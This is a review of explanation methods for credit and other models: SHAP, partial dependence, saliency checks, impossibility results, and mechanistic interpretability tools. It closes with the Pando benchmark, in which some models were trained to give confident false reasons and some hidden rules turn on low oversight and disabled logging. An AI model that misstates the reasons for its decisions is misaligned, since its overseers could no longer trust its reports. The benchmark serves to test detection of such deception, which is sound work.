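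None of the 13 datasets is about lending, which limits how far the results apply to the bank. Selbæk and Hammer excluded a credit dataset because most of its columns had only two values, which makes it hard to tell one kind of curve from another. They also removed a dataset on which the partial dependence curves reproduced a support vector machine so badly that this failure dominated the averages. They acknowledge that this removed evidence of the failure their theory predicts, so the score of 0.702 probably overstates how well partial dependence performs.

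### The best possible set of curves

The *additive projection* of a model is the sum of single-feature curves closest to the model in mean squared error. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if all the features are independent, the partial dependence curves add up to exactly this sum.

The proof splits the model into its average, the separate effect of each feature, and the interactions. When the features are independent, these parts are uncorrelated, and any interaction averages to zero when a single feature is held fixed, as 2*x*₁*x*₂ did in the small model. Curves that each depend on one feature therefore can't capture any of the interaction, and the partial dependence curves capture everything else. This is why no pair of curves can have an R² above 1/3 on the small model. The R² of the additive projection is a property of the model, and a low value means that no set of single-feature curves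 can fit the model well.

Refitting the weights therefore cannot improve the curves when features are independent. Selbæk and Hammer confirmed this on synthetic data, where refitting changed R² by at most 0.4% for three of the four kinds of model and slightly lowered it for random forests. When they gave the features a correlation of 0.85, refitting improved R² by 59% for neural networks but only 4% for random forests. They suggest that neural networks give more extreme outputs for unrealistic combinations of features, which distorts the curves.

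The same condition, independence between features, explains why SHAP came first. SHAP scored slightly below partial dependence on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average. It scored higher only on real data, where features are correlated and the partial dependence curves are no longer guaranteed to be the best. A bank can't assume independence, because income, debts and credit limits tend to rise together.

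### Quality scores that prefer damaged explanations

Developers often use an automatic quality score to choose between explanation tools. Selbæk and Hammer tested six such scores, including their own, on pairs of explanations in which one was a damaged copy of the other. They damaged the copies by adding random noise to some curves and shuffling others, then counted how often each score ranked the intact version higher, which guessing would do half the time.

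Three scores did well. *Faithfulness correlation* was right 98% of the time. It replaces groups of features with their averages and checks whether the output changes as the attributions predict. Selbæk and Hammer's R² was right 97% of the time, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. *Max-sensitivity*, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, was right 96% of the time.

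The other scores failed in different ways. *Infidelity* makes small random changes to the input and compares the resulting change in output with the change the attributions predict. It usually detected noise, but it ranked the intact explanation above the shuffled one only 35% of the time. *Complexity* and *sparseness* ranked the intact explanation higher only about a third of the time overall. Both favour explanations that assign most of the credit to a few features, and noise tends to make an explanation look more concentrated by inflating some contributions at random. Neither score was designed to measure faithfulness, but a bank that picked the tool with the best sparseness score because short explanations are easier to put in a letter could end up with the less faithful one.

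The test damages curves, and Selbæk and Hammer point out that this may favor their own score, which is computed directly from curves. That could affect the ranking of the three successful scores, but a score that rates a shuffled explanation above the original still fails the test.

### Whether the results favour the combined approach

Selbæk and Hammer think their results count somewhat against Rudin's advice to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. They base this on AUC, which they could calculate for the eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The opaque models averaged 0.917. An interpretable additive model, with smooth curves (splines) fitted directly to the outcomes, reached 0.900, and the predictor rebuilt from SHAP reached 0.895. They argue that an organisation choosing the opaque model therefore gains accuracy, and that its explanations convey nearly as much about the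 task as the interpretable model would have. They add that the faithfulness of the explanations can be checked, since the theorem states when the curves are optimal and refitting the weights shows how far a real case departs from it. They accept that AUC does not measure whether people can audit or contest a decision.

The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. The reason to accept an opaque model is its lead over the additive model, which is 0.017. The predictor rebuilt from SHAP falls 0.022 short of the opaque models, which puts it slightly below the additive model. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions, which no additive explanation can convey. In effect, the bank would use an opaque model for its interactions and then give applicants explanations that leave them out. With the additive model, it could give explanations of about the same quality that were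 also completely faithful, because the model consists of the curves used to explain it.

The real data also give weaker support to the claim that the explanations are reliable. Selbæk and Hammer estimate, from synthetic data with a correlation of 0.3, that correlated features lower R² by 1–2% for typical tables. On their 13 real datasets, refitting raised the R² of partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of 15%. Some of this gain may have other causes, such as noise in the curves, but it suggests that correlation lowered R² more than they estimate.

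A high AUC also doesn't mean that an explanation matches the model, because two predictors can rank customers about equally well while giving many of them different scores. Conversely, an explanation can match the model closely but predict actual outcomes much less accurately. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. The surrogate matched those outputs with an R² of 0.92, but its R² on the actual costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the data. The surrogate reproduced most of the network's behaviour, but not the part that made the network more accurate than a simple model.

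Selbæk and Hammer's test measures how well a reader could use SHAP explanations to anticipate how the model will treat the next applicant. It averages the attributions into curves, which removes the differences between people with the same value of a feature. A defender of SHAP could object that this discards information, since one applicant's SHAP values do include the effect of every interaction on her score, as the −2 at (1, −1) shows. The objection is fair for a single letter, but even there the applicant can't tell which part of a number comes from an interaction.

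How much interactions between features matter depends on the task. Friedman compared boosted models that could only add up single-feature effects with ones that could include interactions. Allowing interactions cut the relative error from 0.57 to 0.43 when predicting the titanium content of garnets, but only from 0.61 to 0.59 when predicting the incomes of shopping-mall customers. Additive explanations would have omitted little from the income model with interactions, but there was also little reason to prefer that model to an additive one.

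### Explaining the interactions as well

Interactions can instead be reported separately, and Lundberg and colleagues extended SHAP to do this for pairs of features. At (1, −1), these *SHAP interaction values* are 1 for *x*₁ alone, −1 for *x*₂ alone and −2 for the two together, which matches how the model works. The refused applicant's high debt and short credit history lowered her score by 24 points only in combination, so comparing her with someone who has neither would give 0 for each feature alone and −24 for the pair. She could then see that paying off her debts would restore all 24 points.

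Explaining a prediction by interactions between features takes more computation and more reading than explaining it by single features. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that calculating the interactions in their kidney data with general-purpose methods would have taken more than three years of processor time. For tree models, Wettenstein and colleagues have computed pairwise values 4 to 58 times faster than the older tree method did. The amount to read is harder to reduce, because a model with 23 features has 253 pairs, and interactions can also involve three or more features.

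Even a correct interaction value can be ambiguous. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Sejong Oh, 2026) compares two simple rules, which can be illustrated with lending. The first rule flags anyone with high debts or a recent default, and the applicant has both. The second flags only people with both, and this applicant has only high debts. If the two problems are independent and each affects half of all applicants, the interaction value is −0.25 in both cases. But in the first case either problem alone would be enough to flag the applicant, while in the second, high debts have no effect without a recent default.

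Sejong Oh's method compares what a feature does on its own with what it does alongside the applicant's other features, and checks whether those other features would produce the same effect without it. It then gives each feature a label such as "amplified", "redundant" or "reversed". In the small model at (1, −1), *x*₁ raises the output by 1 on its own but lowers it by 1 alongside the other feature, so the method would label it "reversed". SHAP averages the two effects, giving *x*₁ a value of 0.

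Such differences appear to be common. In random forests trained on four real datasets, 45% to 57% of pairs of features with nearly equal SHAP values received different labels. In a model of medical insurance charges, smoking raised the predicted cost on its own, but its interaction with the customer's other features changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. The method needs about 7,000 model evaluations to explain one prediction from 23 features, roughly as many as LIME. Its labels are less reliable where pairwise values are ambiguous. On models trained on artificial data with known rules, it identified about three quarters of the cases in which one feature duplicated another or switched it off.

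## When feature explanations disagree or mislead

A tool that captures most of a model's behaviour on average can still mislead the reader of a single explanation. Two tools may give different reasons for the same decision, or a tool may produce a convincing picture that hardly depends on the model. The attributions may not contain what an applicant wants to know. Readers may mistake a correct account of the model for an account of the world. A careful bank can prevent only some of these failures.

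### Different tools, different reasons

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation tools on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the tools disagree. They considered tools to disagree when the tools picked different top features, ranked them in a different order or gave them opposite signs. They did not compare the numbers, because LIME's slopes and SHAP's contributions measure different things.

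Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* counts only those in the same position. If one tool lists debt, credit history and income, and another lists credit history, debt and income, their feature agreement is 1 but their rank agreement is 1/3. Two stricter measures also require matching signs, and the last two compare how the two explanations order any chosen set of features.

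They applied the measures to LIME, SHAP and four tools based on the *gradient*, which is how fast the output changes as a feature changes slightly. On a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk categories from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of tools had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning they tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger for German loan applicants, whose records had 20 features. On news text, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two gradient tools that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

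Some of this disagreement arises because the tools measure different things. In the earlier example *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2*x*₁*x*₂, the gradient for *x*₂ at (1, −1) is 3, because raising *x*₂ slightly would raise the output. The SHAP value is −2, because an *x*₂ of −1 gives a lower output than usual. Both are correct despite their opposite signs. The measurements fit this explanation, since tools agreed strongly within two pairs and disagreed between them. One pair, Gradient and SmoothGrad, reports slopes. The other, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, multiplies slopes by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline.

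A bank can avoid this confusion by deciding what it wants to know before it picks a tool. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. They often chose a tool for its theory or recent publication (33%), or because its explanation matched their intuition (32%). Choosing by intuition favours plausibility over faithfulness. One participant noticed that an explanation gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and thought the data might be biased. Someone who always chose the more sensible-looking explanation would miss that warning. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

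*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation tools agree, with an adjustable level of disagreement. But agreement doesn't make the explanations correct, because two tools can share an error.

A single tool can also give conflicting explanations. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data, so a model can rely more on either one. If a lender trains the same kind of model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, SHAP may rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings of this kind.

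They also gave a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and decisive about every pair of features. One model may rely more on the first of two correlated features, while an equally good model relies more on the second. A faithful ranking would have to change between these models, which stability rules out, so the ranking can only declare the two features tied.

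Caraker and colleagues report that averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models reduces reversals to below 1%. The average is a good guide to which features matter for the task. It is less suitable for the refused applicant's letter, because only one of those models scored her, and the average may hide what that model relied on.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

Tools for image models usually colour each pixel by its attribution, producing a *heat map*, or saliency map. If the map for a photograph of a bird highlights the bird, most people will find it convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all.

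In their first test, they replace the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compare each new heat map with the original. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. In their second test, they train a network on images with shuffled labels until it predicts more than 95% of those labels correctly. This network memorises its training images and can only guess on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

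Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from one of the network's later layers. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input gave mixed results. Randomising just the top layers scrambled the signs of their attributions, but the outline of the bird stayed visible.

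The outline survives because these two methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the picture shows through regardless of what the network computes. The structure of image networks also contributes. In a one-layer network that Adebayo and colleagues analysed, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern changes at edges in the image. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures that closely resembled some of the heat maps.

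A similar problem can occur with tabular data. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained the same kind of classifier on breast tumour data twice, once with the real diagnoses and once with random ones. Its accuracy was 96% with the real diagnoses and 36% with the random ones, but the two versions' SHAP explanations of individual cases were hard to tell apart.

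This failure is the easiest to repair, because a developer can run the tests and discard any tool that fails. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats these tests as a minimum that every explanation method should meet. Researchers still use them, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of a newer kind of image network changed greatly when its weights were randomised. But a map that passes can still be inaccurate, because passing shows only that it depends on the model.

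### Questions that attributions cannot answer

The refused applicant probably wants to know what would happen if she changed something. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of attribution methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot reliably predict this for flexible models.

Suppose a model scores people on income alone and gives a woman who earns $40,000 a score of 50, which is also the average score. The SHAP value for her income is 50 − 50 = 0. Between $35,000 and $45,000, the score might rise or fall with income, and the average could still be 50 if scores at other incomes balanced it out. Her SHAP value would therefore be 0 whether a raise to $45,000 increased or decreased her score.

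The theorem covers every method with two properties. One is local accuracy, the adding-up property, which they call completeness. The other is linearity, which means that if the model is a sum of separate curves, each feature's attribution depends only on its own curve. A reader sees the attributions and must decide between two possible behaviours, such as a rising and a falling score. *Sensitivity* and *specificity* are the reader's chances of being right when the first or the second behaviour is the true one, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

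sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin already achieves a sum of 1, so no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing. SHAP has both properties, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to summarise the result as a proof that the two cannot coexist.

The theorem requires two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the comparison data must include values outside the range she is asking about. Second, the model must come from a class flexible enough to behave in any chosen way inside that range and to follow simple straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

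To test whether training often produces such models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They used each explanation method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

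The experiment on the direction of change is weaker evidence than the theorem because it relied on reading a higher attribution as a sign that raising the feature would help. Even in a linear model where more income always helps, someone with a below-average income gets a negative SHAP value. A reader who knew this could correct for it, which the theorem allows for but the experiment did not. Still, people do read attributions naively. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

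The theorem does not apply to every question. If the model is linear, attributions reveal its behaviour exactly. For a small enough change, the gradient gives the right answer. For larger changes, the bank can run the model on an altered application. For example, it can find out whether paying off $5,000 of debt would get the applicant the loan by running the model once, without any attribution.

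Broader questions take more evaluations. Suppose the bank wants to know whether any change of up to δ in one feature moves the output by at least ε, and the output never changes more than *L* times as fast as the feature. Trying *n* random values never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ.

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five evaluations give a 92% chance. The number of evaluations needed rises steeply when features have to change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features would take about 20,000.

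Another possible fix is to attribute outputs to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, and argues that grouping avoids the problem.

### True of the model but not of the world

Scientists often explain a model to learn about the phenomenon it predicts. Nick Oh and Helen Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that accurate predictions and a faithful explanation are not enough for this, however good both become. Neither shows whether the model reaches its outputs in the same way that the real outcomes come about.

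DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Heat maps highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the maps were right that the networks relied on the markers. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

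Testing on new hospitals exposed this shortcut but cannot expose every one. Suppose sick patients lie differently on the X-ray table in every hospital researchers can reach. A model that detects the disease and a model that detects the posture would then make the same predictions on all the available data, so no accuracy test could tell them apart. Researchers would have to alter the images or find a ward that positions every patient the same way, and either would require them to already know something about the disease or the hospital. Even two models that are right about every possible patient could use different mechanisms.

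Oh and Jin consider the reply that researchers could build causal knowledge into the model, so that its structure has to match the world's. They accept that this can work, but point out that the knowledge then comes from the researchers and not from the explanation.

The argument is convincing, but it counts against interpretable models as much as against explanation tools, since a readable scorecard could also give points for an X-ray marker. The heat maps were even useful here because they showed the markers to people who knew these were unrelated to disease.

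### When a local explanation is informative

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* gives a more general account of what a reader can learn from one explanation. The reader starts with a set of models that the bank might be using, such as all decision trees. The applicant's score rules out every model that would have given her a different one, and the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is *informative* if, for some random samples of other customers, it rules out a pattern of scores for those customers that the applicant's score alone left possible.

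The results depend on how flexible the model is. The table also includes two other kinds of explanation. An *anchor* is a rule that covers the applicant and gives the share of similar cases that received the same decision. A *counterfactual explanation* is a changed version of the application that would have received a different decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader also knows that |
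|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function | the slopes are limited and cannot change too quickly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions after all |
| Counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth is limited, or no closer change would have worked |

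More explanations do not help in the uninformative cases, because a sufficiently flexible model can match any finite number of them by changing its behavior in a tiny region around each explained input. SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if their curves can be arbitrarily jagged, because each explanation reports only one point on each curve. A bank with an additive model can solve this by publishing the curves.

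These results suggest that a bank should publish facts about its model's complexity along with each explanation, but that may not help much for the bank's own model. A sum of 300 trees of depth 4 can be as complex as a single tree of depth 1,200. SHAP would then count as informative, but for a tree that deep, the proof uses samples of more than 2^1,200 customers, far more than any bank has.

However, this standard is strict, because the explanation must rule out possibilities with certainty. It is compatible with Selbæk and Hammer's finding that SHAP explanations convey about 80% of the variance in real models' outputs. Trained models are usually much better behaved than the worst possible tree, so explanations are often a good guide to them, but they offer no guarantee in any particular case. The lack of a guarantee matters little to a developer looking for bugs, who can check each suspicion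 against the model. It matters more to an applicant, who usually cannot check anything.

### When the explainer has an interest in the result

All these repairs depend on the bank wanting its explanations to be accurate. A model's owner can make explanations hide what the model relies on. Bordt and colleagues argue that the problem extends beyond deliberate deception, because even standard tools leave the owner many defensible choices.

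They distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging or research, from adversarial ones, where the explainer and the recipient want different things. A refused applicant may want to contest the decision, while the bank would prefer an explanation she cannot contest. The bank chooses the tool, its settings, the comparison data and the model itself, and each choice can change the stated reasons.

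Bordt and colleagues measured how much freedom this leaves. With a common opaque model and the German credit data, every applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted tree model also worked for logistic regression. On diabetes data, a linear model and a random forest made the same prediction 94% of the time, but their SHAP values could differ considerably even for patients who received the same prediction from both. In an artificial example, comparing someone with the whole population instead of their own group moved nearly all the credit from one feature to another.

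Bordt and colleagues argue that for complicated models there is no uniquely correct way to divide credit among the features, so an examiner cannot demand the correct explanation. The examiner can reject a tool that ignores the model, but has no objective reason to prefer one reasonable tool to another.

They conclude that an examiner should set the bank's explanations aside and test the model. Checking whether the explanations match the model already requires the ability to run it on chosen applications. An examiner with that access can look for discrimination directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on independently chosen data.

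They go too far in calling the explanations useless at that point. A counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have been approved with $10,000 more income", is a definite claim that the examiner can test, and a false one would be evidence against the bank. Their argument still holds for what the bank leaves out, because with more than 100 true counterfactuals to choose from, it can report one about income and omit one that would reveal discrimination. The applicant is in a weaker position than the examiner because she sees only what the bank sends her.

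Bordt and colleagues expected inherently interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested them in adversarial settings. A bank could still choose the scorecard whose reasons look best from several equally accurate ones. But it would then have to use that scorecard to make its decisions, and an examiner could read every line of it.

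## Reading a language model's internal features and circuits

Suppose the bank writes out each application as a paragraph, gives it to a language model and asks whether to lend. The model answers "no". Feature attributions can score each word of the paragraph, but the bank also has every number the model computed to reach its answer. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to explain a network from these internal numbers, its *activations*. It could in principle reveal more than testing from the outside, because it examines the computation itself. So far, though, the most elaborate tools have been poor at predicting what a model will do next.

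### From text to answer

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a *vector*, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. It passes these vectors through several dozen layers. In each layer, *attention* carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, for instance from the applicant's debts to the question at the end. An *MLP block* then processes each token's vector separately with thousands of *neurons*, units that each compute one number. Attention and the MLP block both add their results to the vector, so after layer ℓ it is

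*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ − 1) + attention output + MLP output.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a matrix *U*. This gives a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. If "no" has the highest score, the model usually answers "no".

### The logit lens

Since every layer adds to the same vector, an analyst can apply *U* before the model has finished. The blogger nostalgebraist described this method in 2020 and named it the *logit lens*. For example, the analyst takes the vector after layer 10, rescales it as the model would at the end, and multiplies it by *U*. The result shows which token would score highest if the model stopped there. Repeating this for every layer shows where "no" overtakes "yes".

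The logit lens misses information in a form that *U* does not pick up. In a vector of three numbers, for example, the score for "yes" might be the first number and the score for "no" twice the second. After layer 10 the vector is (1, 0.5, 3), so both answers score 1. A later layer adds half of the third number to the second, which gives (1, 2, 3), and "no" wins by 4 to 1. The third number, which settled the answer, was already present at layer 10, but the logit lens showed a tie. The logit lens also doesn't show how a layer produced its vector.

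The logit lens needs no training and little computation. For a model with vectors of 2,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, each use takes about 500 million multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in a fraction of a second.

### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons look like the natural units to study, but early researchers found many that responded to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was *superposition*: a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites a vector *h* as a few active items from a large learned dictionary, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

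*z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Each number in *z* is the activity of one item. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, which leaves most items inactive. Each column of *D* is the vector that one item stands for. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* on millions of activations to minimise the loss

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ.

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector, and the second is a penalty on activity. If λ is 0.1, an item with an activity of 2 adds 0.2 to the second term, so using it lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2. Information that changes the vector only slightly therefore tends to be lost, even if the model's answer depends on it.

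A common variant fixes the number of active items and minimises only the squared error. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used this variant with 32 active items per token and a dictionary 64 times as long as the vector. In the largest model they studied, Pythia-6.9b, a vector has 4,096 numbers, so the dictionary for one layer has about 262,000 items. Its autoencoder has about 2.1 billion parameters, nearly a third as many as the whole model. They trained each autoencoder on 100 million tokens.

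To name an item, researchers collect the passages in which it is most active and ask another language model to describe what those passages have in common. Heap and colleagues used a model with 70 billion parameters to write these descriptions. A bank's analyst might then find that items labelled "high debt" and "short credit history" were active while the model processed the application. But the analyst could not tell from this which of the items, if any, led to the refusal.

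### How a high reconstruction score can mislead

To check an autoencoder, developers put the rebuilt vector back into the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. They measure predictions by the model's own *loss*, which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the model's loss is 2.0, rises to 2.2 with the autoencoder inserted, and is 10 if the analyst replaces the layer's activations with zeros. The score known as *loss recovered* is then

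1 − (2.2 − 2.0)/(10 − 2.0) = 97.5%.

The score is high because the baseline is so weak. A loss of 10 is as bad as guessing at random among about 22,000 tokens, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If replacing the activations with zeros had raised the loss only to 4, the same autoencoder would have scored 90%.

An increase in loss is more informative when expressed as the cut in training computation that would cause it. Loss falls slowly as developers use more computation. Suppose that no model can get below a loss of 1.7, and that the excess above 1.7 is proportional to the computation raised to the power −0.15. If an autoencoder that "recovers" 97.5% of the loss raises it from 2.0 to 2.2, the excess grows from 0.3 to 0.5. A model trained with (0.5/0.3)^(1/0.15), or about 30, times less computation would have the same loss.

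Estimates for real autoencoders are similar. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq calculated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually cut a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, 2024). He added that studying how items in different layers interact requires inserting several autoencoders, which may do more damage. In the replies, Leo Gao agreed that loss recovered "gives misleadingly big numbers". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also agreed with the criticism but warned that the right curve for converting loss into computing is hard to find. Nanda prefers to report the plain change in loss, which is 0.2 in the example.

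### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Unlike loss recovered, which depends on the model's ability to predict text, other popular scores may not depend on anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues tested this with the kind of check Adebayo and colleagues had used on heat maps. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random numbers in place of the trained weights.

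They then had a language model describe a sample of 100 items from each autoencoder. To score each description, they gave it to the model with passages in which certain tokens were marked, and the model had to identify the passages that marked the tokens where the item was active. In many settings, items from random networks scored about as well as items from trained ones, and in the largest model the results overlapped from layer to layer. Several measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations were also similar for trained and random networks. Only a control, in which every token received fresh random numbers each time it occurred, scored close to chance.

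The explanation probably lies in the text itself. Even a random network produces a consistent pattern of activations for the word "mortgage", so an autoencoder can devote an item to it, and "the word mortgage" accurately describes that item. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how many different tokens activated each item. In trained models, but not in random ones, the items became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts.

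So the autoencoders do find something in trained models that random models lack, but the usual scores can fail to detect it. The gap between trained and random models was clearer in small models, and an earlier study of chess-playing networks found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A bank that wanted to rely on an autoencoder would have to run its own comparison with a random model.

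### Circuit tracing

An active item labelled "high debt" shows that the information is present. In *Circuit tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic try to show what the model does with that information by building a replacement model whose parts people can read.

The replacement swaps each MLP block for a *transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the block's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single vector. On a given run, the transcoders' outputs differ somewhat from those of the MLP blocks. The analyst adds the difference back as an *error term*, so the replacement gives exactly the same answer as the original. The analyst also freezes the attention patterns at their values from the original run. These patterns determine how much information each token receives from every other token.

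With these parts fixed, the direct effect of one active item on a later one is the earlier item's activity multiplied by a constant. If "high debt" has an activity of 3 and the constant is 2, it contributes 6 to the later item "risky borrower". The analyst calculates all these effects to build a graph that runs from the words of the application through the items to the answer, then deletes the weak connections and labels what remains. The analyst can test the resulting explanation by suppressing "high debt" in the original model and checking whether the answer changes.

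The error terms make the replacement's answer match the original model's, but nobody can interpret them. If 2 of the 8 units of activity in "risky borrower" come from error terms, a quarter of its activity has no explanation. Freezing the attention patterns also leaves out why the model connected one token with another, which may be the most important step. The graph covers only one application, and a different applicant may activate other items, so the bank can't read a general lending rule from it.

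This is also the most resource-intensive of these tools. It needs a trained transcoder for every layer. With 32 active items per token and layer, a 200-token application in a 30-layer model produces 192,000 active items. Someone then has to cut the graph down to a size that a person or an AI agent can read.

### Gradients and relevance patching

If the bank only wants to know which parts of the application affected the answer, it can use *backpropagation*, the procedure developers use in training, instead of a dictionary. Let Δ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". Backpropagation works backwards through the layers and calculates how fast Δ changes with each number in each token's vector. Adding up the sizes of these slopes over the words that describe the applicant's debts gives one number for debt, and the same method works for income and every other field. One explanation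 takes about as much computation as three ordinary runs of the model.

A slope describes only the effect of a very small change. Suppose a unit inside the model adds up warning signs but never outputs more than 1. If the signs add up to 4, the unit outputs 1, and making one sign slightly stronger or weaker does not change the output. The slope is therefore zero, and the gradient attributes none of the output to the warning signs, although removing all of them would reduce the output to zero.

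Jafari and colleagues introduced *relevance patching*, or RelP, in 2025. It replaces the slopes at such points with other coefficients. One of its rules uses the ratio of output to input, which is 1/4 here, so the four units of input together get credit for the whole output of 1.

The word "patching" comes from a slower experiment, in which an analyst copies one activation from a run on a different application, perhaps one with low debts, into the run on the applicant's own and records how the answer changes. This measures the actual effect but takes a separate run for every activation. RelP estimates all the effects together from two forward runs and one backward run, multiplying the difference between each activation's two values by that activation's coefficient. The estimate can be wrong where the rules describe the network badly. A score for each field also doesn't show how much debt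 the model treats as excessive, or whether debt matters only in combination with something else.

### Predicting models with hidden rules

In April 2026, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues published *Pando*, a benchmark that tests whether any of these tools help someone predict a model's decisions. They fine-tuned 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions, each by a hidden rule. The rules were decision trees that used one to four of ten named fields. The decisions were about buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy. For instance, a model might answer "yes" if oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70.

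The models also differed in how they explained themselves. A third of them learned to follow each answer with the true reason. Another third learned to give a confident false reason, which cited only fields that the rule ignored. The rest had no training in giving explanations. Zhong and colleagues varied this because a tool can appear to reveal something hidden when the examiner could simply have asked the model. They proved that a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

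√(*I*/2),

where *I* is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's answer, beyond the examples, the model's own explanation and the new case itself. If the model's explanation already gives away the rule, *I* is zero and so is the possible gain.

The examiner was a pair of language models. It received ten cases with the model's answers and, in most versions of the test, one tool's output for those cases. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule that fitted this evidence, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that the examiner predicted correctly, for each way the model had learned to explain itself.

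| Evidence besides the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The margins of error are about two points either way. Autoencoder features, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable improvement over the ten examples alone. Relevance patching added 4.7 points for models without explanations. When the models explained themselves truthfully, the best method was to start their reply with "no, because" and let them finish the sentence. But with the dishonest models, an examiner who used this method did slightly worse than one who didn't ask. In practice an examiner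 doesn't know whether a model is honest. This favours relevance patching, because its accuracy hardly depended on the model's honesty.

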